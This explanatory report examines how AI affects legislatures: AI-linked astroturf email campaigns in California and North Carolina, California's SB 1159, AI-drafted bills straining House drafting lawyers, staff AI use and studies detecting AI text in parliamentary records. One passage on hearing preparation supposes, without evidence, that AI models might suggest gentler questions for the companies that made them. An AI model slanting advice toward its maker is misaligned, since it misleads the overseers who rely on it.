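In February 2026 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that, according to public records, the emails came through CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology reprinted the article as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the owner of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules. Klink didn't answer questions about who had paid for the campaign.

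The district's staff were already suspicious. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that several messages in different people's names came from the same CiviClick address, although software that sends messages on behalf of real supporters might also use one address for many people.

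Staff then contacted 172 of the named senders, and five replied. Two confirmed sending a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. A Sierra Club campaigner later reached four more people, who also denied writing, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026). The Sierra Club, an environmental group, had supported the rules, so its check was less neutral than the district's.

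These denials are good evidence that some of the messages were forged, but they give almost no indication of how many. The forged share of the sample could be anywhere from under 2 percent, if all 167 people who didn't reply had really sent their messages, to 99 percent, if none of them had. Out of 20,000 emails, the lower figure would mean about 350 forgeries. The people who did reply may also be unrepresentative, since someone whose name was used by a stranger has more reason to answer. The district said it had too few answers to reach a conclusion.

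The number of emails isn't proof of forgery either. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region. To get 20,000 messages, it would have needed about 4 percent of them to agree, which is not an absurd rate for a paid campaign. (Vector Political reports a slightly higher reply rate for its campaign texts, though replying takes less commitment than writing to a regulator.)

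It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. The *Los Angeles Times* said it didn't know how the campaign had used AI. Takemura reports that Clevinger has since denied using AI for this campaign but confirmed that his company sells AI tools that personalise messages. The Sierra Club's Dylan Plummer told Takemura that he was "highly skeptical" of that denial. CiviClick also denies sending messages without people's consent. According to *Planning Magazine*, the district looked for suspicious language patterns and examined the emails' metadata, but as of June 2026 it had not definitely concluded that AI was involved.

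In March 2026, 22 state and local elected officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate this case and a similar one in the Bay Area, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Takemura reported that month that no formal investigation had begun.

### Did the emails change the vote?

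The headline on the reprinted article says the comments swayed the decision, but the article itself says only that the emails "almost certainly influenced" the board, and attributes this to unnamed people inside the agency. The agency's spokeswoman wouldn't comment on it.

Klink made a stronger claim in *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored article in Campaigns and Elections, where he said that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference." But both he and CiviClick benefit if clients believe this. When the *Los Angeles Times* asked about the emails, he described them more modestly as part of a larger effort that included almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups.

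The board had other reasons to vote no. The top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles had warned that his office would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Two years earlier, a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many of those who opposed the rules worried about the cost. The gas company and its allies had also spent months telling people that the rules were a ban, a claim that Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026) calls incorrect. Some of the pressure from local governments was therefore real, even if it was partly based on a false claim.

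The rules would have passed if two of the seven members who voted no had voted yes, so even a small influence could have been decisive. But neither the *Los Angeles Times* nor Takemura quotes a member who changed their mind because of the emails. The emails were unusual enough that they seem likely to have had some influence, but it is much less certain that the rules would have passed without them.

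The board also differs from a legislature. Some of its members hold elected office elsewhere, but it was making one technical rule, and it normally hears from almost nobody on such rules. Congress gets large volumes of mail on many subjects, so 20,000 emails would stand out less. Legislators can also ignore their mail, while agencies often have a legal duty to take public comments. But a state legislator or city councillor with one or two staff may be as easy to surprise as the air district was.

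The story had become less accurate by the time it reached the state legislature. In a letter supporting a bill on the subject, a coalition of local government associations wrote that a consultant had used AI tools to generate the emails, and that "many" people had told the district they knew nothing about them. The district had heard this from three people.

### Forged letters in the Bay Area and North Carolina

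A similar campaign targeted the San Francisco Bay Area's air district. The Common Sense Coalition, a group organised by a local business association, emailed board members through Speak4, another company that advertises its use of AI. The *San Francisco Chronicle* found at least ten messages sent in people's names without their consent. "This was forged. I never wrote the letter," said Anthony Clewis of San Pablo. As in Los Angeles, it isn't clear whether AI wrote the messages.

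In North Carolina, CiviClick sent emails supporting a gas pipeline to county commissioners, who serve as the county's elected legislature. Two commissioners replied to people they thought were their constituents, and learned that those people hadn't written and knew nothing about the emails. Kreps and Kriner used replies to measure how well fake messages worked, but here replies exposed the messages as fake. This suggests that forgers take a larger risk when they use a real person's name than when they invent one, at least if the recipient answers personally and the reply reaches the person named.

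### California's ban on fake participants

Cabaldon introduced SB 1159, a bill on AI and public participation, on February 18, 2026, the day after the *Los Angeles Times* published its article. The state assembly passed it 74 to 0 and the senate approved the final version 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor signed it on September 30. Reporters raised the alarm and legislators acted within eight months, so fire-alarm oversight worked fairly well in this case.

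The law has two main parts, which GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces. Under the first, AI systems don't count as people in seven state laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking and similar matters. The second bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted or appeared before a government agency. People can still use AI to help with their own messages, as long as they don't send far more than a person ordinarily would.

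The first part of the bill may not change much. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis written for legislators, notes that no agency was treating AI systems as people, so "it is not entirely clear what effect this bill will have". Partly for this reason, the committee had the ban on faking participation added to the bill.

The ban is more useful, but it has gaps. The section that contains it sets no penalty. The ban covers only fakes made with AI, so if Clevinger's denial is true, it wouldn't have covered the campaign that inspired it. It also refers to a "governmental agency", which the section doesn't define, so it's somewhat unclear whether the ban covers emails to state legislators. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes the change only as a requirement that public comments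 at local government meetings come from real people.

Agencies may also use software to check whether a message contains AI-generated content. Another state law requires large AI companies to provide such tools, but the committee describes them as covering audio, images and video, so they would be little help with an email.

### What a flood of mail means when it is cheap

This example uses invented numbers to show how cheap AI campaigns could make a flood of mail a less reliable sign of real concern. Suppose a legislator's office deals with 1,000 issues over several years, and constituents care about 200 of them. A flood of mail arrives on 80 percent of those 200 issues, which makes 160 real floods. On the other 800 issues, organisers produce a flood only 2 percent of the time, which makes 16 misleading ones. So 160 of the 176 floods, or 91 percent, reflect real concern.

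Now suppose cheap AI campaigns raise the 2 percent to 30 percent. There are still 160 real floods, but there are now 240 misleading ones, so only 160 out of 400 reflect real concern. The office should therefore lower its estimate from 91 percent to 40 percent, even though the district's concerns haven't changed.

We can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. If *f* is the chance of a flood when the district doesn't care, the chance that a flood reflects real concern is (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × *f*).

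| Chance of a flood when the district doesn't care | Chance that a flood reflects real concern |
|---|---|
| 2% | 91% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 30% | 40% |
| 80% | 20% |

In the last row, a flood of messages is equally likely whether or not the district cares, so the office's estimate stays at 20 percent.

AI would also help real constituents write, but this can't make up for the loss. Even if the district sent a flood of messages on every issue it cared about, the 40 percent would rise only to about 45 percent.

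An office that hasn't noticed the change will still trust floods and will be wrong about most of them. But it will probably notice soon, because newspapers report these campaigns, staff hear about them from other offices, and constituents complain when someone uses their names. An office that knows 40 percent of floods reflect real concern may decide not to look into any issue where real concern is less likely than not. It would then ignore all 400 floods, including the 160 in which its constituents really were worried.

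That would be an overreaction, because a flood still doubles the chance of real concern from 20 percent to 40 percent. It is a good reason to look into the matter, though no longer a good reason to change a vote. But looking into it takes staff time. Cabaldon said at a senate hearing, transcribed by CalMatters, that a city of fewer than 10,000 people might get 20,000 to 50,000 comments two days before a vote. It would be obvious that most of the comments couldn't come from residents, but nobody would have time to find the ones that did.

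### Ignoring the volume

The easiest response is to discount mail that arrives in bulk. This takes almost no work, and offices have always done it with form mail. Kreps and Kriner recommend giving less weight to the amount of text and relying more on polls and town meetings.

AI-written messages can make it harder for officials to notice real constituents' concerns, even when every sender is real and sincere. Many people use form letters because they lack the time or confidence to write their own, and some now use AI for the same reason. A British service called Objector, for example, reads planning applications, looks for grounds for objection and drafts a letter. The couple who designed it estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours trying to work through the planning process. If many people use such a service, officials will face content flooding, meaning so many messages that they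 can't tell which deserve attention.

Discounting constituent mail because some of it is fake could also discourage people from writing. In Neblo's survey, more than 40 percent of those who had not contacted their representative thought members of Congress didn't care about their concerns. That belief would become more accurate if offices started ignoring mail. Organised groups with lobbyists would lose much less, because they have other ways to reach a legislator.

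### Checking who sent a message

Offices can instead ask for a name and address, and ignore messages from outside the district. This stops messages from invented constituents and people in other states, but not forgeries like those in the California cases, which used the names of real local residents.

A test that the sender is human would stop a program from sending 20,000 messages by itself, but it has a similar gap, because someone who passes it could still type another person's name. O'Reilly reports that in 2024 the US House passed a bill that would have required human verification for comments submitted electronically to federal agencies, which don't have to check who commenters are. The South Coast district is considering something similar.

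To verify a sender's name, an office would have to confirm each message through an email address or phone number it already knows belongs to that person, or ask for official identification. More thorough checks will put off more people. Kelly Hickler, a planner who has written guidance on public comments, told Planning Magazine that people may stay away because they fear a data leak, and suggested asking for little more than a ZIP code. Asking for so little information protects real commenters, but it would hardly slow down a forger.

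Some people also have good reasons not to give their names. California lets people comment at local meetings under an alias, and the campaign group Oakland Privacy argued against SB 1159 partly because officials would have to invade people's privacy to find out which comments came from humans. An employee who wants to warn a committee about an AI company's safety problems might never write if the committee demanded identification first. Offices could keep a separate, confidential channel for such people, since the value of a warning like this depends on its evidence and not on how many people send it.

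The First Amendment Coalition, which defends press freedom and open government, worried that an agency could avoid answering a records request by claiming that it came from an AI. Reporters and researchers often send the same request to many agencies, and they may use AI to do it. SB 1159 allows this only if the volume is consistent with ordinary participation, and an agency may think that a hundred requests from one reporter isn't ordinary. Such refusals could make it harder for outsiders to find the problems that legislators later investigate.

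Sampling is less intrusive because most senders never hear from the office. Staff choose some messages at random and ask the named people whether they wrote them. If 90 percent of the real floods among the 400 in the invented example passed a check like this, but only 10 percent of the misleading ones did, then 144 real floods and 24 misleading ones would pass. About 86 percent of the floods that passed would therefore reflect real concern, which is nearly as high as before AI campaigns became cheap.

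This is hard in practice. At the South Coast district's response rate of about 3 percent, staff would have to contact roughly 3,400 people to hear from 100. Phone calls might get more answers than emails, but they take longer, and people may mistake an unexpected message about their opinions for a scam. An office also shouldn't assume that people who don't answer are fake.

The 10 percent in the example is probably too optimistic as well. Sampling finds forged messages, but an organiser can persuade real people to write about something most of the district doesn't care about, and those people would truthfully confirm that they sent the messages. AI seems to be good at this kind of persuasion, since in the British petition experiments it got people to sign mainly when they already agreed with the cause.

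### Sorting mail with AI

AI can also help offices read the messages they receive. Schneier on Security's *AI as Sensemaking for Public Comments* argues that AI could pick out what is distinctive in each person's comment, though people usually expect it to make comments seem alike. If 20,000 emails contain only six arguments, staff could read six summaries and judge each argument on its merits, regardless of how many people sent it.

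This works less well when the office wants to know how many people care, because a tally of forged messages is wrong however accurately a model counts them. As O'Reilly's article puts it, "You cannot cluster your way to truth when the signal itself is counterfeit." Neblo makes a similar point and warns that sorting tools could favour the loudest or most automated voices.

Offices could also use software to find and remove AI-written messages. Kreps and Kriner mentioned detectors that were close to 90 percent accurate. Suppose an office gets 1,000 messages, of which AI wrote 100, and its detector is right 90 percent of the time about both kinds. It will flag 90 of the AI messages, but also 90 of the 900 that people wrote. Half of the flagged messages would therefore come from people who wrote without AI. The other 90 might include many from real constituents who had asked AI for help, such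 as people with disabilities or people who don't write English well. An office that deleted every flagged message would probably lose more messages from real constituents than fake ones.

A smaller drawback of using AI to group messages is that a constituent's unusual complaint may end up in a large group of ordinary ones, where nobody reads it. Staff can reduce this risk by reading some messages from each group and every message the software can't place, but this takes up some of the time the software saved.

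### Asking people who didn't write

The last option is for legislative offices to choose whom to ask instead of waiting for mail. Polls do this cheaply, but people often answer questions they haven't thought about. Neblo's alternative is the Deliberative Town Hall, usually an online meeting in which ordinary constituents discuss an issue with their representative. Because the office invites the participants, an organiser can't gain influence by sending more messages.

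Neblo and his colleagues have run experiments with these meetings for 19 years. Neblo reports that people who had previously taken little part in politics prepared for the meetings, turned up and contributed more than those who already call their representative's office. Ninety-four percent of participants said the meetings were very valuable for democracy and that they would do another. Some meetings had more than 7,000 people.

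These results are encouraging, but people who accept an invitation and stay for a discussion are likely to enjoy it more than others would. More than 70 percent of people in the survey said they were willing to talk to members of Congress about important issues, but Neblo notes that people overstate what they will do. He has also spent much of his career designing these meetings. Probably the most serious problem is that offices, as he says, don't have the time or resources to hold them regularly. He hopes AI will free up staff time for them by handling routine requests, as "a subsidy for human attention, not a substitute", but offices might use that time for other things.

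A town hall also can't replace the mail, because staff learn only about the questions the office thought to ask. If a government computer system wrongly cuts off a woman's benefits, she needs someone to read her letter, and she may be the first person to tell the office about the fault. Her letter is useful even if nobody else writes, because staff can ask the agency for her file and check her claim. An office that moved staff from the mail to town halls would know more about what its district thinks, but it might never learn about problems like hers.

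## Is AI adding to legislative staff capacity or using it up?

A letter about wrongly stopped benefits is useful only if someone on the legislator's staff has time to read it and call the agency. AI saves many congressional staff time by searching, summarising and drafting for them. It also creates work for a much smaller group, the expert lawyers who have to correct bills that other people write with it. So far the time savings seem modest, and the extra work seems smaller than some headlines suggest. No study has measured how either affects oversight.

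### Staff and budgets before AI

Congress hired many more committee staff in the 1970s, but their numbers fell after Republicans won both chambers in 1994. According to TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity*, the legal scholar George Yin found that the drop was especially sharp at Ways and Means, the House committee that writes tax law. Yin also found that partisan staff played a larger role in tax legislation after 1990, while the nonpartisan experts of the Joint Committee on Taxation did more revenue estimating and less drafting.

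The support agencies have shrunk too. In *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request* (2026), Robert Newlen, the acting Librarian of Congress, told House appropriators that the Library had more than 5,000 staff in the early 1990s and has about 3,100 now. The Library includes the Congressional Research Service, but most of the Library's staff don't advise Congress, so the drop exaggerates the loss of policy expertise. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills would cost, expects to shrink from 274 positions to about 268 in 2026 because of cybersecurity costs.

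The Office of Technology Assessment would have been the obvious body to advise Congress on AI. It had about 140 staff and cost a little over $20 million a year when Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it again. Instead, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) began writing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. That team does similar work, but inside an agency whose main job is auditing.

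The House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) would cut GAO's budget by about a quarter, or $200 million, to $611.9 million. An amendment to give GAO more money failed in committee by 27 votes to 33, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026).

Congress's total budget rose from $4.4 billion in 2016 to $7.1 billion in 2026, well ahead of inflation, though that budget also pays for police and buildings. The 2027 bill would raise the budgets of House members' offices by 6 percent to $900 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. If the bill passes, members will be able to hire more or better-paid generalists, while the agency that audits the executive branch for them will shrink.

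### How much difference do staff make?

Devin Judge-Lord, Eleanor Neff Powell and Justin Grimmer provide some of the best evidence that capacity affects how much legislators do. They filed more than 400 freedom-of-information requests covering 2007 to 2020 and hand-coded over 511,000 records of congressional correspondence. More than 80 percent of these contacts were on behalf of constituents, such as a veteran with a benefits claim, according to the Ford School's *Experienced members of Congress and larger staffs improve constituent services* (2026).

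Longer-serving members did more policy work and more constituent work than newer ones. Judge-Lord and his colleagues think staff are a likely reason, because members who become committee chairs get more staff. But chairs also gain other powers, including control of the agenda, so the effect may not come from staff alone.

The finding doesn't cover the quality of the work, but volume still matters for oversight because an office that contacts an agency for 50 veterans has 50 chances to notice that the same thing keeps going wrong. If AI lets each caseworker handle more cases, it should help in the same way, provided someone still reads the cases closely enough to see the pattern.

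### Bills that take longer to fix than to write

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel employs nonpartisan lawyers who turn members' ideas into legal text. In 2023 and 2024, it prepared 21,484 amendments and 30,494 bills, nearly three for every bill members introduced. Its head, Warren Burke, gave these figures in his 2025 testimony to House appropriators, *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*.

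Staff and outside groups have started sending bills written with Claude or ChatGPT to the House office that drafts legislation. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* summarises an investigation by Politico, which spoke to eight current and former officials who had worked in or with the office. One person who had advised the office on AI said its lawyers spend "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than they would need to write the bills themselves.

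That is plausible. A lawyer who starts from an idea can ask what the member wants and then write it, but one who starts from 20 pages of finished text has to work out what each clause is for and whether an odd phrase is deliberate or a mistake.

The typical errors are small but can change who benefits from a law. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that AI has trouble choosing between a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant. A $1,000 credit cuts a person's tax by $1,000, while a $1,000 deduction saves only $220 for someone taxed at 22 percent. Someone who owes no tax gets nothing from the deduction but could still receive a grant.

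Definitions are another problem. A bill that defines "state" as the 50 states may exclude Washington, D.C., and tribal nations from a programme. AI also cites the wrong parts of existing law. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, called this a sure way of putting "thousands of bugs into our legal system".

Better models will probably make fewer mistakes with citations, and ordinary software can check many citations. Mistakes about whether to use a credit or a grant are harder to fix because the member often hasn't decided between them. A drafting lawyer would notice and ask. An AI model can ask too, but when staff tell it to write a bill, it will usually write one without asking.

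Tax law used to depend on such conversations. TaxProf Blog describes how Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, questioned committee staff about their policy choices before he wrote anything. In the mid-1990s, Ways and Means began to require legal text before it debated a proposal, so the text was often written before the policy was fully thought out. AI makes it easier to skip the conversation. Staff may then learn less about legislation, because they learn to understand it mainly by drafting it with Burke's office.

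The office has been growing, but its lawyers are less experienced on average. It had 47 attorneys in 2018, with an average of 15.5 years of experience, and 73 in April 2025, with an average of 12.1. Multiplying these figures gives about 730 years of experience in 2018 and 880 in 2025, so the office has more expertise in total. But the number of attorneys with at least 30 years of service fell from about nine to about seven, and the experts in each field of law also have to train the newcomers. When Burke next testified, in March 2026, the office had 78 attorneys, and 58 percent had served less than ten years.

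### Has there been a flood of bills?

Politico reported that requests to the office had risen 72 percent. That figure compares the first 60 days of the 119th Congress, which began in January 2025, with the first 60 days of the previous Congress, but Gizmodo's *It's Absolutely Terrifying* repeated it as an increase for all of 2025. The Next Web found a much smaller increase in the March 2026 testimony, which covers the first 13 months. If the office counted requests the same way both times, subtracting the 60-day numbers from the 13-month numbers shows how requests changed after the first 60 days.

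| Period | Requests, 118th Congress | Requests, 119th Congress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| Rest of the first 13 months | 18,708 | 17,616 | −6% |
| First 13 months in total | 21,979 | 23,239 | +5.7% |

After a busy start, the office received fewer requests than in the previous Congress. This is hard to reconcile with AI causing a surge in requests, because AI use was spreading throughout the period. Members may just have sent in their ideas earlier. The previous Congress also started slowly, since the House didn't elect a speaker until January 7, 2023.

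AI also isn't needed to explain the longer-term rise in the number of bills introduced. House members introduced 6,536 bills in 2015–2016 and 10,564 in 2023–2024. Nearly 80 percent of that increase had occurred by the end of 2022, only weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

But the number of requests doesn't measure how long each one takes. Nobody has published the share that now arrive as AI drafts, but suppose it is one in ten and each takes 50 percent longer than usual. With 5.7 percent more requests, the total work would rise by about 11 percent, less than the roughly 15 percent increase in attorneys since 2024. If the share were half, the work would rise by 32 percent, and the office would fall behind.

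Burke was more cautious than the headlines. In March 2026 he wrote that his office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload" in the near future, which suggests he expected most of the increase to come later. He added that text from outside the office often takes significantly longer to review, whether a person or a computer wrote it. The 13 months ended just as Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, was becoming available to every House office, so the next set of figures will be a better test.

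Since 2025, the office has saved time by letting members ask it only to format their text, without legal review, so its lawyers can concentrate on bills whose sponsors want their help. This could also let an AI-written bill reach the House floor with its mistakes uncorrected, although Politico found no case in which either chamber had voted on a bill written entirely by AI.

### Eighty million amendments in Italy

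Legislatures faced machine-written text before language models existed. In 2015 the Italian senator Roberto Calderoli opposed a constitutional reform that would have greatly reduced the Senate's powers. He used software to produce more than 80 million amendments, most of which differed only in small details of wording. The Senate's president, Pietro Grasso, ruled about 72 million of them inadmissible because they would have blocked the chamber's work indefinitely. Voting on that many at one a minute, day and night, would have taken about 137 years. The Senate passed the reform that October, but voters rejected it in a referendum the following year.

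A procedural ruling was enough to defeat this attempt at obstruction. The US House has similar protection, since its Rules Committee decides which amendments come to a vote. Burke reports that members filed more than 1,387 amendments to the 2025 defence bill after it left committee, and the House agreed to 338.

Grasso's job was easier because the amendments were obviously mass-produced. A language model could write 5,000 amendments that each raise a different point, and a presiding officer who rejected them all together might also reject the opposition's real objections. The House's drafting lawyers are less protected than the House floor because they serve every member and can't reject a request for being badly written.

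### What staff use AI for

AI use is common in Congress, but nobody has measured it well. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* draws on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staff. They use AI to write speeches and press releases, sort mail, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. About half of the 6,000 Copilot licences the House bought in 2025 are in use, but that figure leaves out staff who prefer other tools, including some who use personal accounts.

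Sydney Broome, a press secretary, said AI saves her three or four hours a week, mostly on research such as finding local reporters. She doesn't use it to write anything in her boss's name. Others are less strict. In the summer of 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed an amendment summary that still contained the words "Claude responded". Luna said that most staff use AI and she hadn't used it to write the amendment itself.

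House guidance bars staff from giving a chatbot constituents' personal information or letting it finalise legislation. Most of the staff who spoke to the Post didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which the House or Senate had punished someone for breaking them. Some members have added their own checks. Senator Elissa Slotkin's staff must take AI training, can't use AI for final products such as speeches, and face unannounced inspections.

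Hearing preparation is the use closest to oversight. One aide told the Post that his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses and help write members' questions. This could help a committee with too few experts, but a committee that used AI to prepare for a hearing on AI would be taking advice from a product made by one of the companies it was overseeing. Leach found that senators already pick up the industry's language from witnesses, and a chatbot could be another source of it. No one seems to have tested whether AI models suggest gentler questions for their own makers, though the experiment would be fairly easy to run.

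AI's effects may be largest in legislatures with the fewest staff. South Dakota legislators have no full-time staff, and state senator Amber Hulse uses AI for policy research, constituent email, speeches and bills. A legislator in her position gains more from AI than a member of Congress does, but has nobody to check its work.

### Traces of AI in official texts

Researchers have also looked for AI-written text in what legislatures publish. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell older parliamentary texts from AI-written versions of them, then applied it to British written statements and to motions by members of the Swedish parliament. Texts from before ChatGPT show how often the classifier wrongly flags human writing as AI-written.

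| Texts | What the classifier flagged | Before ChatGPT | Latest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| British written statements | The whole text | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| British written statements | At least one paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% |
| Swedish motions | The whole text | 0.03% | 6.5% |
| Swedish motions | At least one paragraph | 1.0% | 9.4% |

Suvanto and colleagues found no text that disclosed the use of AI. The increases are much too large to come from false alarms, unless people's own writing has become more like AI's. But British written statements normally come from government ministers, so those figures reflect the executive more than the legislature. The latest British period is also only four months long. The Swedish figures are better evidence about legislators, and they suggest that AI wrote or heavily edited about one motion in fifteen.

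*the em—dash em—beds in Congress* (Czuma, 2026) used a cruder sign of AI use. It counted long dashes without spaces around them in 146,239 press releases from members of Congress. AI models often use these dashes, while American press offices traditionally don't. The rate was nearly flat from 2021 to 2024, then roughly doubled in 2025. It also rose in offices that were there for the whole period, so new members can't explain all of the increase.

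Czuma treats the result as exploratory because it failed a check he had set in advance. Too many releases still contained a dash from the standard heading. These leftover dashes probably don't explain the increase, since they did not become more common in 2025. But some of the increase could come from offices hiring new staff after the 2024 election.

In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker asked whether AI had changed what members do. He ran the Congressional Record and every bill from the last two Congresses through detection software. The software flagged a quarter of the Record's documents from the most recent three months as AI-generated. Most use was in written additions to the Record, which are often tributes and congratulations. AI had largely written 26 percent of these additions, but only about 3 percent of floor speeches.

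AI-written speeches were wordier, used "we" more than "I", and referred less often to particular bills. They also scored as more socially progressive than other speeches by members with similar views, by about 30 percent of the gap between the parties. Decker found no such difference in substantive bills. He thinks the speeches reflect AI's writing style and the kinds of occasion for which staff use it, rather than a change in ideology. Because he had Claude score the texts, the scores may also partly reflect how one AI model scores another's prose.

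Decker also found that members who used AI didn't introduce more bills than their earlier record would predict. That is some evidence against both a surge in legislation and a large gain in productivity. But the number of bills is a poor measure of what staff do with saved time. A reader from the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff to use AI, replied that AI could be affecting oversight, casework or the quality of bills without changing their number. An aide who finishes a tribute in five minutes instead of an hour might use the saved time to study an agency's budget or to write more tributes.

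### Where AI saves work

The Comparative Print Suite, the most reliable AI tool in the House and one of the narrowest, shows how a bill would change existing law. This is hard to see from a bill that only says to strike one phrase and insert another. If the software can't place a change with confidence, it returns an error. The tool also helps with oversight, because a committee can see more quickly which of an agency's powers a bill would alter.

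Summarising bills is harder for AI. The Congressional Research Service has a backlog of thousands of bills to summarise, so it tested six AI models on about 1,000 bills over two years. Less than 3 percent of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026). The models were probably well behind today's best, and a summary with no false statements could still fail for being incoherent or irrelevant. Even so, the result suggests that staff take a risk when they rely on such summaries without reading the bill.

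Karen Donfried, director of the Congressional Research Service, now plans to use AI for smaller steps, such as alerting analysts to bills that will soon reach the floor, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*.

Congressional staff had already built something similar. Zachary Florman, a House communications director who says he can't code, used AI to make a tool that tracks bills coming to the floor. Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* reports that it also summarises each bill, gives arguments for and against, and lists page numbers so readers can check it. It flags procedural moves by the majority that busy staff might miss. Representative Keith Self's office has also built a summary tool, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil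 Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*.

AI can also help a party get around gridlock. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) describes how the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, built a "Byrd Bot" to write budget proposals that comply with the Senate's Byrd Rule. The rule requires every provision in a certain kind of budget bill to affect the budget. The minority can't filibuster these bills, so they need only a simple majority to pass the Senate. A tool that finds more ways to comply could let a majority pass more of its programme without the other party, although it can't turn a rule on reporting AI incidents into a budget measure.

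In casework, the most promising tools would help offices share what they learn. The House is developing one called CaseCompass, which would pool anonymised data on constituents' cases from different offices. The House CAO's *Semi Annual Report* (2026) describes significant progress on it. If ten offices each have two constituents whose benefits stopped for the same reason, each office may miss the pattern, but someone looking at all 20 cases would probably see it. Pooling cases would make casework more like police-patrol oversight.

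### Training people or building a platform

In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation asked for funding to expand Congress's capacity to use AI. Wilson requested $1 million to create a Congressional Capacity and Technology Office, whose six staff would train House members and their aides, hold office hours and write practical guides. Wilson also asked for $650,000 so that eight support offices and agencies could try AI tools, and $500,000 to speed up security reviews, which can take more than a year.

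The Library of Congress asked for $5.4 million for its own AI platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). The platform would let the Library adapt models to legislative data and keep confidential requests private. Newlen warned that without it, "we will be left behind, as will Congress."

Wilson objects that the Library wants more accuracy than any AI system can reach, so an expensive platform might go unused. She also thinks custom models bought through multi-year contracts would be out of date before they arrived. Her second objection is strong, given how quickly commercial models improve. The first is less convincing, since members trust the Congressional Research Service because it is so careful. Still, the alternative to an imperfect summary is often no summary, or one that a member's office has made with a chatbot.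 The service could publish AI summaries clearly labeled as not checked by an analyst.

Confidentiality is a better argument for the platform. A question from a committee's staff can reveal whom the committee is about to investigate, so the service shouldn't send it to an outside company without firm protections. But the Library might get those protections through a commercial contract and build less itself.

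The case for a training office is fairly good, though Wilson's organisation already provides such training and so has a stake in the idea. If about half the Copilot licences are unused and most staff don't know the rules, more licences won't help much. The House already has an AI Center of Excellence, but Wilson says it has had no dedicated staff or funding. Staffing it might be simpler than creating a new office.

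As of July 30, 2026, neither chamber had voted on the 2027 budget for the legislative branch. None of the 18 amendments that the House Appropriations Committee considered would have paid for the technology office or the Library's platform. The committee's bill would give the Congressional Research Service $3.6 million (2.6 percent) more. The Library says it needs about 2.7 percent more just to cover higher pay and prices, so the increase would leave little for anything new.

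Both proposals are mainly about using AI. To judge a company's answers, a committee would need people who know how companies build and test AI models, and neither proposal would provide them. Rackey's request for money to hire subject experts for committees comes closer, as would reopening the Office of Technology Assessment. At its old budget, adjusted for inflation, the office would cost a little over $40 million a year, or about 0.6 percent of what Congress now spends on itself.

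## Do divided legislatures still pass laws and hold inquiries?

Congress has lost many committee staff and in-house experts since the early 1990s, but it still passes a large volume of law, mostly with votes from both parties. Its oversight is less dependable. Committees investigate a president from the other party much more than one from their own, and several House committees hold far fewer hearings than they did in 2007 and 2008.

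### Counting laws and counting failures

The political scientist David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) found that between 1946 and 1990, Congress passed about as many important laws and held about as many major investigations of the executive under divided government as under unified government, when one party holds the presidency and both chambers. Mayhew chose the laws using journalists' end-of-session reviews and later histories by policy specialists. He counted only investigations that appeared on the front page of the *New York Times* on at least 20 days. He has since continued the list of laws, most recently in *List of important enactments, 2021-2022*.

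*The Dynamics of Legislative Gridlock, 1947–96* (Binder 1999) bases its gridlock score on newspaper editorials. A list of laws can give a different picture because it leaves out everything Congress failed to do.

Suppose editorials discuss 20 issues during one Congress, which settles 12 of them. Its gridlock score is the share left unsettled, 8 of 20, or 40 percent. The next Congress faces 30 issues and settles 15, so its score is 50 percent. The second Congress did better by Mayhew's method because it passed more laws, but worse by Binder's because it left a larger share of issues unsettled.

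Binder found that conflict inside Congress, for instance between the House and the Senate, may cause more gridlock than conflict between Congress and the president. That helps explain why Mayhew found that divided government had so little effect.

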